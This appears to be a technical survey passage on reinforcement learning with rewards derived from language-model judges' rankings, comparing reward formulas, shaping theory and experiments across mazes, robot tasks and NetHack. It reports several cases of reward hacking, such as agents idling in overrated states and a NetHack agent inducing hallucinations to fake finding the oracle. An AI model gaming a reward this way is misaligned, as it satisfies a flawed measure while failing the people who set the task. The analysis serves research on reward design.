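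Sharing a score model between agents increases the number of rankings over which errors can average out. In the master's thesis *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, Lin (2025) extends the confidence-weighted loss to teams and trains one score model for all agents with the same role. The five pistons in Pistonball share a model and its 1,000 ranked pairs, so an error about one piston can offset an error about another.

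Comparing each score model with the judge that supplied its rankings shows how much averaging took place in the mazes. The table gives the number of pairs each score model ordered correctly, with the change from the judge's accuracy in brackets.

| Judge | NoLock | Lock | MultiLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 77% (+8) | 55% (+1) | 66% (+8) |
| Mixtral | 89% (+13) | 74% (+9) | 66% (+6) |
| Llama-3 70B | 98% (+5) | 97% (+8) | 96% (+6) |
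| GPT-4 | 100% (0) | 98% (0) | 99% (0) |

Mixtral ranked 76% of the NoLock pairs correctly, and its score model ranked 89% correctly, making less than half as many errors. In Lock, Llama-3 8B's score model barely improved on Llama-3 8B's own rankings, from 54% to 55% correct.

Llama-3 8B's errors in Lock were not necessarily systematic, since random errors would have looked much the same. Suppose that training on similar states amounts to a majority vote among three independent answers, each correct with probability q. The vote is correct with probability q²(3 − 2q). That would raise an accuracy of 76% to 85%, but an accuracy of 54% only to 56%, because a few extra votes help little when the judge is close to guessing. The accuracy predicted by this crude model is within about four points of the actual accuracy for every score model in the table.

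The case for systematic error is slightly stronger for GPT-4 in Lock. Three independent votes would have removed nearly all of its 2% of wrong rankings, but its score model was still wrong on 2% of pairs. A score model trained on correct rankings made no errors, so the network could have done better. The evidence is weak, though, because it rests on only about 20 wrong pairs in 1,000.

The table shows only how often the score model put two states in the right order. It doesn't show whether the remaining errors are small, which would do little harm, or large.

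### Uncertainty in one part of a maze

Lin and colleagues studied the size of the differences by training score models on artificial rankings in MultiLock, a maze with six rooms in two rows. The agent starts at the top left, crosses the upper row to the right, and returns along the lower row to the goal room at the bottom left. They drew a heat map for each of three score models, colouring every square by the score of the state in which the agent stands there.

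When every ranking was correct and certain, the scores rose smoothly along the route. The start and goal rooms lie one above the other, but their scores were far apart because the route between them is long.

For another map, Lin and colleagues set the confidence to 50% for all pairs in which the agent was inside one marked block, and left the other rankings certain. The gradual rise still appeared everywhere outside the block. When they set the confidence to 50% for all pairs, every square had the same score.

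The map with the marked block is the most useful of the three because it suggests that uncertain rankings in one area need not distort the scores elsewhere. But the test conditions were favorable, since the uncertain rankings were split exactly in half and all the others were correct. A real weak judge's rankings will be split unevenly in the uncertain area and include some mistakes outside it.

### Contradictions between pairs

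A judge can also contradict itself without ever changing an answer. Take three states A, B and C, any two of which are one action apart, and a judge that always ranks B above A, C above B, and A above C. Its confidence is 1 on every pair. On its own, each ranking would push two scores apart without limit, but the three differences have to cancel:

(score(B) − score(A)) + (score(C) − score(B)) + (score(A) − score(C)) = 0

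If B scores 1 above A and C scores 1 above B, then A is 2 below C and the total loss is 2.75. The loss is lowest, at 2.08, when all three scores are equal. The score model therefore learns nothing from this fully confident judge, just as it would learn nothing from one evenly split on every pair.

A judge that says yes to every step contradicts itself on just two states if the data include a step and its reverse, because it approves both the move from A to B and the move back. If both steps appear equally often, they cancel and the two states get equal scores, so this kind of position bias removes guidance without misleading the agent. But when the agent can't undo a step, no reverse step cancels the yes, and the later state gets a higher score.

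A larger network would not resolve the cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can represent cyclic preferences. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Bradley–Terry scores can fit a judge's preferences exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. This condition is hard to meet even for a judge with a consistent order. If the judge prefers B to A 90% of the time and C to B 90% of the time, it must prefer C to A 98.8% of the time for the scores to fit exactly.

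Now suppose this judge is evenly split between A and C. The loss is smallest when B scores 0.58 above A and C scores 0.58 above B, which puts C 1.15 above A. Theorem 1 seems to imply that A and C will get the same score, but its proof covers only the part of the loss that comes from comparing A and C. The other rankings also involve these states and keep their scores apart.

The even split also reduced the two confident differences, which would each have been 2.20 otherwise. The loss treats the judge's inability to tell which state is better as evidence that the states are equally good. Christiano and colleagues distinguished these cases by leaving out any pair that a rater could not compare.

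Language models produce cycles, at least when they compare text. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more of them in GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons of chatbot answers than in GPT-4-Turbo's. The proposed explanation is that the weaker judge can't detect the differences in quality, so its biases determine its choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether random variation alone could produce such contradictions. If it could, a model that usually prefers x to y and y to z would prefer x to z at least as often as it prefers either x to y or y to z. Every combination of model and dataset violated this condition significantly, even after controls for the order and labels of the options. More queries would not remove these contradictions. It is unknown whether they are common when models compare neighbouring states of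 a maze.

### Confident mistakes

Theorem 1 depends only on whether the judge's answers are consistent. If nine of ten answers favour the wrong state, that state's score ends up 2.20 higher, the same lead the right state would have had with nine correct answers. If all ten are wrong, the difference grows without limit. The theorem therefore protects against wrong rankings only to the extent that they are well approximated by inconsistent ones, as Lin and colleagues assume.

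In MultiLock, a judge could be confidently wrong if it ranked states by straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the walls. It would prefer the lower edge of the start room, since the goal room is just below it, and would rank the state after the first step towards the correct door below the state before it. Lin and colleagues' prompt guards against this by listing the rooms in order and working through an example that measures the distance to the next passage, but a weak judge may not follow the prompt.

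These rankings would never form a cycle, because they depend only on a single number, the distance. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes the equivalent for text, a steady preference for concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent this preference perfectly, and it reverses the ranking whenever it outweighs the difference in quality. Averaging across similar states doesn't help, since the judge makes the same mistake in all of them. A heat map of the scores would be as smooth as one from correct rankings, but its peak would be in the wrong place.

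## How scores become rewards, and where ranking errors go

A score model trained on a weak judge's rankings gives some states scores that are too high or too low. How much a wrong score harms the policy depends on the rule that turns scores into rewards. Write σ(s) for the score of state s, and suppose that an action takes the agent from state s to state s′. Researchers use the scores in three ways:

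- *Direct reward* is the score of the new state, σ(s′).
- *Potential-difference reward* is the change in score, σ(s′) − σ(s).
- *Potential-based shaping* keeps the task reward and adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to it. The function Φ, the *potential*, can be the score itself or a rescaled version of it.

Christiano and colleagues used direct reward, as did much of the later work on learned preferences. Lin and colleagues proposed the potential-difference reward and used it without the task reward.

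### One wrong score in a corridor

Take a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts on square 0 and the goal is square 5. The correct score of each square is its number, but the judge has misread something about square 2, and the score model gives it 6 instead of 2. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets these rewards:

| Step | Direct, correct scores | Direct, one wrong score | Difference, correct scores | Difference, one wrong score |
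|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 5 | 5 |

With direct reward, the error adds 4 every time the agent enters square 2. With the difference reward, the error adds 4 when the agent enters the square and subtracts 4 when it leaves, so the total is still 5.

Under direct reward, an agent that steps back and forth between squares 1 and 2 earns 7 per round trip, and one that waits on square 2 earns 6 per step. Under the difference reward, neither the round trip nor the waiting earns anything.

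Rewarding an agent for progress without penalizing it for going back is an old mistake. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

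The gains and losses cancel only if every change in score counts. In the team version, Lin sets an agent's reward to zero whenever that agent stays still. If a teammate's move lowers the agent's score from 3 to 2 while the agent is still, the agent gets no penalty, but it then gets a reward of 1 for bringing the score back to 3. In principle, it could collect this reward repeatedly.

### When all scores are equal

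If a judge's answers are evenly split on every pair, all squares in the corridor get the same score, say 2. The difference reward is then zero everywhere, which is what Lin and colleagues want when the judge's answers contain no information.

Direct reward gives the agent 2 per step for as long as the episode lasts. With γ = 0.99, staying in the corridor for 100 steps yields a return of about 127, while walking to the goal in five steps yields 9.8, so the agent learns to avoid the goal. If every score were −2, the agent would learn to end the episode as soon as possible, which in Hopper means falling over. The rankings determine only the differences between scores, so they don't determine which of these happens. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that bonuses an agent can collect at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish.

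Researchers who use direct reward therefore adjust it first. Klissarov and colleagues applied a threshold in *Motif*, and Lin and colleagues followed Christiano and colleagues in normalising direct rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalising removes the arbitrary constant, but it also enlarges small differences. Compare two judges on a corridor of five squares:

| | Square 0 | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
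|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge, scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Good judge, normalised | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Guessing judge, scores | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| Guessing judge, normalised | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The guessing judge's scores differ only by noise, but normalisation turns them into the same five numbers as the good judge's, in a different order. The difference reward preserves the gap in size between the two judges' signals, since a step changes the good judge's score by 1 and the guessing judge's by at most 0.04.

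This protection lasts only if nothing rescales the rewards later. Many implementations of PPO rescale their estimates of how good each action was so that the estimates in every batch have a standard deviation of 1. This could enlarge the noise again if no larger reward is present. Lin and colleagues' list of PPO settings does not mention this step.

### What the differences add up to

The totals in the corridor ignored discounting, which makes a loss on leaving a state count for slightly less than the earlier gain on entering it. If the agent starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, its return under the difference reward is

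return = [σ(s₁) − σ(s₀)] + γ·[σ(s₂) − σ(s₁)] + γ²·[σ(s₃) − σ(s₂)] + …

Here σ(s₁) appears once with a factor of 1 and once with a factor of −γ, which leaves (1 − γ)·σ(s₁). In the same way, σ(s₂) keeps a factor of γ − γ², or (1 − γ)·γ. Only σ(s₀) has nothing to offset it. In a task that never ends, the return is therefore

return = −σ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ⁻¹·σ(sₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

The sum on the right is the return under direct reward. The agent can't affect σ(s₀), and multiplying every return by the same positive number, here 0.01, doesn't change which policy is best. So in an endless task, the two rewards have the same best policies, whether the scores are right or wrong. Any advantage of the difference reward must come from how the agent learns.

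Mazes do end, and this changes the result. If the episode stops after T steps, no later step takes back the final score:

return = −σ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ⁻¹·σ(sₜ) + γᵀ⁻¹·σ(s_T), with the sum now running from t = 1 to T − 1

The last term equals what the agent would collect by staying in s_T forever, because (1 − γ)·(γᵀ⁻¹ + γᵀ + …) = γᵀ⁻¹. The difference reward therefore counts the final state as if it lasted forever, while direct reward stops once the agent reaches it. Even with correct scores, an agent on square 4 earns more under direct reward by waiting there, for up to 400, than by entering the goal for a single reward of 5. Under the difference reward, waiting is worth 0 and entering the goal is worth 1.

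Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is σ(s_T) − σ(s₀), which depends only on the scores of the first and last states. Wrong scores in between don't affect the return, but neither does the length of the route, so the agent has no incentive to take a shorter one.

A wrong score can still make the highest-return policy one that never reaches the goal. In the corridor with a 6 on square 2, an agent that walks to the goal has a discounted return of 4.94, while one that stops on square 2 and waits has a return of 5.95, because it never loses the 3 points for leaving. If the wrong score had been 4, below the goal's 5, waiting would have returned 3.97 and walking to the goal 4.92. The difference reward prevents the agent from gaining by repeatedly visiting an overrated state, but the agent may still settle there if the state scores higher than the goal. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues,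 2025) uses the term "semantic trap" for cases in which an agent prefers the rewards of intermediate steps to completing the task.

### Why the agent may learn faster from differences

PPO measures each action against the return that a second network, the value network, predicts from the current state. Before training, these predictions are close to zero. On square 3 of the corridor with correct scores, a step to the right then gives a reward of 4 under direct reward and a step to the left gives 2, so both look better than expected. Under the difference reward, the same steps give +1 and −1.

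Lin and colleagues' settings make this early phase matter. When their PPO agent evaluates an action in a grid world, each further step into the future counts for about 0.79 times as much as the one before (0.99 × 0.8), and the value network's predictions supply the rest. Before those predictions are accurate, updates depend mostly on the next five or so rewards. The sum of five direct rewards mainly reflects where the agent already was, while the sum of five differences reflects how far it moved. Using differences stops helping once the value network predicts accurately, because in an endless task the two estimates of an action's value then differ only by the constant factor 1 − γ.

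Under the difference reward, a wrong score also does the most damage early in learning. In the corridor, the step from square 2 to square 3 is correct, but it earns the only negative reward on the route. An inexperienced agent may learn to avoid that step, even when the goal's score is high enough that continuing to the goal is the best policy.

### The step-penalty test

Lin and colleagues argue that the difference reward makes a step penalty unnecessary because ordinary discounting is enough. Their main experiments still use a constant step penalty with both rewards in every environment except Reacher, which has a torque penalty. They explain that both rewards lead to reward hacking without such corrections.

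They therefore tested how much the size of the penalty matters, using the Lock maze and a score model trained on correct rankings. One set of runs subtracted a constant at every step, with values from 1 to 1.8, according to Lin's thesis. Another set multiplied the reward at step t by a discount raised to the power t, with discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999. They trained three times with each setting.

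The difference reward gave similar learning curves across the constant penalties and worked well with the common discount of 0.99. With direct reward, many of these penalties kept the agent from learning the task, and the discount also needed further tuning.

The corridor example may explain the failures. In a long corridor with evenly rising scores, normalisation puts the squares next to the goal about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Under direct reward, an agent waiting there receives about 1.7 per step, so finishing is better only when the penalty exceeds roughly that amount. Penalties between 1 and 1.8 are mostly too small. Under the difference reward, waiting gives no reward, so any penalty makes it a loss. This explanation is only plausible, because the scores in Lock may be distributed differently.

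A small penalty can also offset some wrong scores. In the short corridor with a 6 on square 2, a penalty of just over 0.01 per step makes walking to the goal the best policy under the difference reward. Unnormalised direct reward would need a penalty above 6. Lin and colleagues did not test this, because all of their rankings were correct.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping goes further and prevents wrong scores from changing which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding the reward F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a task leaves its set of optimal policies unchanged, for any function Φ. It also proves that any extra reward of a different form may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

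The difference from Lin and colleagues' reward is the factor γ in front of Φ(s′). Add up the shaping terms along a path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Now Φ(s₁) appears with factors of γ and −γ, and Φ(s₂) with γ² and −γ², so these terms cancel. In an endless task with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's choices can't affect it. For single decisions, Klassen's version of the proof shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same. This holds for any policy the agent follows afterwards, so shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies.

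Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately break the cancellation in *World Potential Model*. They have a language model judge how far an agent has progressed through a list of milestones, and they use the result as the potential. Their shaping term uses γ, but they discount the return by the smaller γ·ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The potentials of intermediate states therefore still affect the return, which rewards the agent for making progress early. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.99, their formula gives Lin and colleagues' difference reward plus the task reward.

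### The condition on final states

In an episode of T steps, the shaping terms add up to γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the agent can influence s_T. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of how this can mislead the agent. From a state with potential 0, one action ends the episode at a goal with task reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another ends it at a goal with task reward 100 and potential 10. With γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for the first goal and 109.9 for the second. The agent prefers the goal with no task reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

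Grześ solves the problem by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. A state that ends one episode can keep its potential in others that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last step's shaping reward to zero, but that doesn't work because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier.

With the wrong 6 on square 2 and γ = 0.99, the five shaping terms in the corridor are 0.99, 4.94, −3.03, 0.96 and −4. The last is negative because entering the goal subtracts the potential of square 4. Their discounted sum is zero, as it would be with correct scores, so the wrong score does not change the total return.

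*Event2Reward* (2026) uses this method for robots. It adds the discounted change in predicted progress to the task reward and sets the potential of terminal states to zero.

### An objection to the difference reward

Müller and Kudenko (2026) argue in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that Lin and colleagues' method departs from this framework and can therefore learn suboptimal policies. The difference reward leaves out γ, keeps the score of the final state, and replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. The corridor example supports their objection, because when square 2 has a score of 6, the best policy under the difference reward is to stop there.

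But Lin and colleagues could not simply correct the formula, because without a task reward, proper shaping gives every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀), and the agent has nothing to learn from. The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policies of the task reward, so it doesn't help when there is no task reward. The difference reward can work alone because of the terms that the objection is about.

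The objection is therefore strongest where the environment can detect success reliably, as in a maze. There, leaving out the task reward makes the policy depend needlessly on the judge's scores. If the judge is the only source of information about the goal, shaping isn't an alternative.

Müller and Kudenko's own method, VLM-PBRS, uses a small vision-language model to build the potential. They test it on MetaWorld and on Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm has to open a microwave or flip a switch. Training starts with a period of exploration without guidance and then repeats these steps:

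- Sample pairs of images at random from everything the robot has seen so far. They need not be consecutive, and the robot has to reach a situation before the judge can compare it.
- Give the judge each pair with a short description of the goal. It answers 0 or 1 for the better image, or −1 if it sees no difference.
- Train a preference model r on the answers with the same loss that Lin and colleagues use.
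- Turn its output into a potential, recalculate the shaping rewards of stored experience, and continue training the policy.

The judge labels 20 pairs every 4,000 steps, or roughly 5,000 pairs in a million-step run. It is either the 16-billion-parameter Ovis2 or the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, each of which fits on one graphics card.

The potential is zero in terminal states and otherwise

Φ(s) = λ · sigmoid(r(s)), with λ = 0.9

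The sigmoid keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9, below the task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A final step into the goal therefore has a reward of 1 − Φ(s), which is at least 0.1. Without this limit, a correct final step could have a negative reward. In the corridor, for example, the step from square 4 into the goal loses 4 points, and a task reward of 1 would not make up for it. The best policy would be the same in theory, but an agent that has rarely reached the goal might learn to avoid it.

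The potential changes whenever the judge supplies new labels. Müller and Kudenko cite an earlier proof that the guarantee still holds under such changes, but they suspect that frequent changes may slow learning.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may take a very long time to find. Some agents learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such an agent makes the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if its initial Q-values were based on the potential.

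A potential thus gives the agent initial guesses about the value of each state. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is each state's true value under the best policy, because the agent then has little left to learn. A weak judge's guesses may be worse than none, and the agent must correct them through experience. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that wrong labels can make learning slower than with the task reward alone, and they vary the labels' accuracy to measure the effect.

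Limiting the potential makes progress near the goal hard to distinguish from waiting, even when the judge has ranked every pair correctly. Suppose a correct step raises the preference model's output from 5 to 6. The potential rises only from 0.894 to 0.898, so with γ = 0.99 the shaping term is −0.005. The agent loses a little reward for making progress, though less than the 0.009 it would lose by standing still.

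Good potentials don't always speed up training much either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with standard shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and found that training converged only marginally faster with the potential-based rewards. But they were much less sensitive to scaling, which is consistent with the robustness that Lin and colleagues found in Lock.

For some training algorithms, the guarantee removes the useful signal along with the errors. *Tev* (2026) trains agents on long tasks with GRPO, which runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If the potential is zero at the end and there is no discounting, the shaping terms add up to the same number on every attempt, so when all the attempts fail, the totals don't show which came closest.

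*Tev* therefore keeps the final progress in the reward and gives up the guarantee. A successful attempt still earns more than any failed one, and a failed attempt earns more the further it gets. According to *Tev*, this is safe only because its measure of progress is exact. With scores from a weak judge, a failed attempt that ended in an overrated state could earn more than one that had almost succeeded.

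## What a less reliable judge does to the trained policy

In theory, the rewards described so far limit the damage from ranking errors. The simplest test of how much damage remains in practice is to change only the judge and see whether the policy still learns the task. In the experiments below, the judge ranks each pair once.

### Four judges in the mazes

Lin and colleagues gave all four judges the same prompts and trained a separate score model on each judge's rankings in each environment. For each score model, they trained five policies with the potential-difference reward and five with direct reward, each from a different random start. For comparison, they also trained policies on the task reward and, in the mazes, on a score model built from correct rankings. According to the learning curves in Lin's thesis, training lasted about 180,000 steps in NoLock and Lock and 700,000 in MultiLock.

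Policies trained with the potential-difference reward learned fastest and reached the highest final return when the rankings were correct or came from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B. In the two mazes with locked doors, they did at least as well as policies trained with the task reward. Llama-3 70B gets about one ranking in ten wrong in those mazes, so the method evidently tolerates some errors.

With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B as the judge, neither learned reward produced a working policy in Lock or MultiLock, where these judges rank between 54 and 65% of pairs correctly. The potential-difference reward failed there with one answer per pair, even though it was designed for unreliable judges. Lin and colleagues report no such failure in NoLock, although Llama-3 8B's accuracy there is only 69%.

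The five policies for each judge and reward appear to share a single score model. If so, the repeated runs measure the effect of chance in training the policy, but not in which pairs the judge saw or how it answered them. The researchers also tuned the training settings by hand and list one set per maze for all judges. Other settings might have suited the weaker judges better, such as a shorter training run for the score model, which would give it less time to memorise wrong rankings.

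### How a minority of errors can stop learning

Mixtral's score model in Lock orders 74% of pairs correctly, so most steps towards the goal should earn a positive reward. The policy still learns nothing from these rewards, and a simplified calculation suggests one reason.

Suppose that under the potential-difference reward, every correctly scored step towards the goal earns +1 and every wrongly scored one earns −1. Early in training, PPO evaluates an action mostly by the rewards that follow it, each weighted 0.79 times as much as the one before. A wrongly scored step followed by two correctly scored ones totals −1 + 0.79 + 0.63, or 0.42, so the agent still has a reason to take it. Two wrongly scored steps in a row need four correctly scored ones after them to give a positive total. Three in a row total −2.42, and even an endless run of correctly scored steps afterwards adds only 2.39, so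 the agent learns to turn back at that point, however good the rest of the route is.

If errors fell on steps independently, a 20-step route would contain three wrong steps in a row with these probabilities:

| Judge in Lock | Pairs its score model orders correctly | Chance of three wrong steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | under 0.1% |
| Mixtral | 74% | about 22% |
| Llama-3 8B | 55% | about 68% |

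The figure for Mixtral seems too low to explain a complete failure, but long runs of wrong steps are probably more common than the table suggests. A score model's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the network gives similar states similar scores, so a mistake about one square probably extends to its neighbours. The agent also has to find the key and the door by chance before it can learn about the rewards behind them. The calculation is rough, since real score differences vary in size, but it shows why a moderate fall in accuracy can make a successful policy fail instead of making it slightly worse.

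### Hopper, where direct reward did better

In the three robot tasks, the potential-difference reward mostly matched the alternatives or did slightly better. In Reacher, it beat direct reward and came close to the hand-designed task reward. In Hopper, it had a small advantage when GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B was the judge. But direct reward trained the better policy with Mixtral and Llama-3 8B.

Lin and colleagues suspect that the weaker judges simply rewarded going faster. That would explain why these judges' scores were poor, but not why they harmed the potential-difference reward more than direct reward.

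The way each reward adds up offers a possible answer. Suppose the judge always prefers the faster state, the score model learns the robot's speed exactly, and we ignore discounting and penalties. One robot runs at a speed of 2 for 100 steps. Another speeds up evenly from 0 to 3 over ten steps and then falls, which ends the episode.

| | Steady runner | Robot that speeds up and falls |
|---|---|---|
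| Total direct reward | 200 | 16.5 |
| Total potential-difference reward | 2 | 3 |

With direct reward, the robot's total reward is the sum of its speeds, which is roughly the distance covered and so close to the task's objective. The potential-difference reward rewards only acceleration. Once the robot is up to speed, it gets no more reward for staying upright and loses none by falling while moving fast. Normalising the direct rewards would change the numbers, but a steady runner that is faster than the average state would still gain reward overall.

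This explanation was made after the fact, and nobody has tested it. It also requires that GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B judged states by more than speed, since otherwise the policies trained on their feedback should have had the same problem.

If this account is right, the weaker judges made a systematic error, like a judge that ranks maze states by straight-line distance. A reward that shrinks when the judge is unsure would not shrink here, because the judges would be consistently wrong rather than unsure. Whether such an error does harm depends on how the reward is computed from the judge's scores. In Hopper, a judge that prefers faster states gives a nearly correct reward if its scores are added up over an episode, but a poor one if the reward is the difference between scores.

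### One judge, three team tasks

The later study of teams by Lin and colleagues suggests that whether a judge is weak depends on the task. Three sets of rankings came from GPT-4o, the quantised Llama-3.1 70B and Llama-3.1 8B, and a fourth came from a rule the researchers wrote. They trained three policies on each set, using the potential-difference reward and a separate PPO learner for each agent.

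| Task | Training steps | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 70B, quantised | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Switch | 250,000 | Best possible return | Slower learning | No useful policy |
| Victim-Rubble | 210,000 | Best possible return | Best possible return | Best possible return |
| Pistonball | 18,000 | Useful policies, slower learning | Best policy, learned quickly | Best policy, learned quickly |

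In Two-Switch, the judges ranked as their sizes would suggest. In Victim-Rubble, all three judges were good enough, and in Pistonball, the smallest judge helped more than GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues say GPT-4o had some trouble understanding how the pistons physically move the ball.

The paper doesn't explain why Llama-3.1 8B failed in one grid world and succeeded in the other, but the prompts suggest a reason. In Two-Switch, the judge has to assume that the other agent will make the best move for the team, then decide whether this agent's action fits with that move. To do this, it has to work out which switch each agent should take. The Victim-Rubble prompt already contains much of the plan. It lists each piece of rubble with its position, marks the pieces that block the only passage to a room, and states which agent should do what first. The judge then has to apply these instructions to one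 step, which a small model may manage even if it could not have worked out the plan.

So a judge's reliability depends on what the task demands and how much of the reasoning the prompt already contains. The weaker judges' loss of accuracy in the mazes with locked doors also supports this. A model's score on a general judge benchmark or its parameter count can at best suggest which model to try.

The result in Victim-Rubble also raises doubts about the answers that researchers treat as correct when they measure a judge's accuracy. Policies trained on the human-written rule learned slightly more slowly than those trained on GPT-4o's rankings. The rule says that the agent must always clear the rubble that blocks a passage first. But an agent that is still learning may first reach a piece that blocks nothing, and clearing it right away is then quicker than coming back for it. If GPT-4o ranked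 such a step as progress, measuring its accuracy against the rule would count the better answer as a mistake.

The paper gives the policies' results but no ranking accuracies for these judges, so it can't show whether Llama-3.1 8B ranked more pairs correctly than GPT-4o in Pistonball. Llama may have made fewer errors, or its errors may have done less harm. The difference could also be partly luck, because there are only three policies per judge and they again seem to share one score model.

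### Model size and wording in NetHack

*Motif*, from 2023, contains an earlier comparison of judges of different sizes. Klissarov and colleagues had the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 compare the same 500,000 pairs of NetHack messages. The judges' datasets therefore differed only in their labels, which removes one source of luck. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the third level of the game's dungeon. The researchers also gave it the learned score as a direct reward. They ignored scores below a threshold and reduced the reward for a message the more often it had already appeared in the episode.

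The agent reached the third level more often with larger judges, and never with the task reward alone. Size therefore mattered within one model family, on a task where judging requires some knowledge of the game. But the paper shows the success rates only as a chart, and the models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a recent small model would do.

The wording of the prompt could matter too. In another task, the agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With the usual prompt and Llama 2 70B as the judge, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, which no earlier method had managed without human demonstrations. But it hardly ever left the first level. It had learned to wait for a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then kill and eat it. While hallucinating, the agent sees monsters as other characters.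 If it survived long enough without attacking, one of them would eventually look like the oracle, and the environment counted the task as completed.

Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the prompt without intending to change its meaning. The new version called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the judge to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. An agent trained on the resulting labels went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference to performance when the task was to maximise the game's score.

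Calling the first set of labels less accurate than the second would be misleading, because the learned reward mainly taught the agent to survive and fight, which are sensible preferences in NetHack. The trick arose when the judge's preferences were combined with a flawed task reward, and an agent trained only on the task reward did not discover it. The success rate counted every hallucinated oracle, so the result looked good. Measuring the judge's accuracy or consistency would not have revealed the problem.

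The judge's preferences also shaped the policy's behaviour when the researchers changed them on purpose. Telling the judge to prefer agents that collect gold and avoid combat led to 106% more gold than a prompt without hints about preferences. Telling it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, while telling it to prefer going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. A consistent preference can strongly affect the policy, whether it comes from an instruction or a misunderstanding.

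### Labels with a controlled error rate

Judges of different sizes differ in many ways besides accuracy. To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model in VLM-PBRS, their method based on potential-based shaping, with a program that reads the simulator's exact state. The task was to open a door with a robot arm. Given two images, the program chose the one in which the door was closer to its target position, or, if the door was in the same place in both, the one with the gripper nearer to the handle. It then reversed a fixed share of its labels at random to reach a chosen accuracy between 0 and 100%. The researchers trained 20 policies at each accuracy level.

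Higher accuracy generally led to faster learning, and even labels that were only 60% correct helped compared with the task reward alone. Since these errors are random, the scores should behave much like those from a judge that gives split answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The score difference for a typical pair is small but has the right sign at 60% accuracy, while at 40% the sign is reversed, so the potential leads the robot away from the goal.

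Policies trained on labels that were less than 50% correct tended to do worse at the start than policies trained on the task reward alone. But they learned to open the door even when every label was wrong. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and the robot eventually found the task reward by exploring. If the agent were trained on the potential-difference reward alone and every label were wrong, nothing would correct it, and it would learn to move away from the goal.

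Müller and Kudenko also write that all the runs with shaping, including those with incorrect labels, outperformed the runs with only the task reward. This contradicts their statement about the early stages unless they mean the later stages or the final result. They suggest that even a misleading potential may make the robot explore more efficiently. If that is the reason, part of the benefit at 60% may come from exploration rather than from the content of the labels.

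### The same labels used in two ways

With real judges, the results follow accuracy less closely. Müller and Kudenko measured the accuracy of their two small vision-language models on 10,000 comparisons per task, using images from successful demonstrations. They then trained five policies per task in two ways, with their own shaping method and with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues that uses the learned score directly as the reward. They added the task reward to the RL-VLM-F score.

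| Task | Judge's accuracy | With potential-based shaping | With direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 47.7% | Slightly better than task reward | Worse than task reward |
| Door Open | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse |
| Window Open | 54.7% | Better | Better |
| Button Press | 59.4% | Better, also than a hand-designed reward | Interfered with learning |
| Light Switch | 60.4% | Better | Interfered with learning |
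| Top Burner | 70.2% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Microwave | 75.3% | Better | Better |

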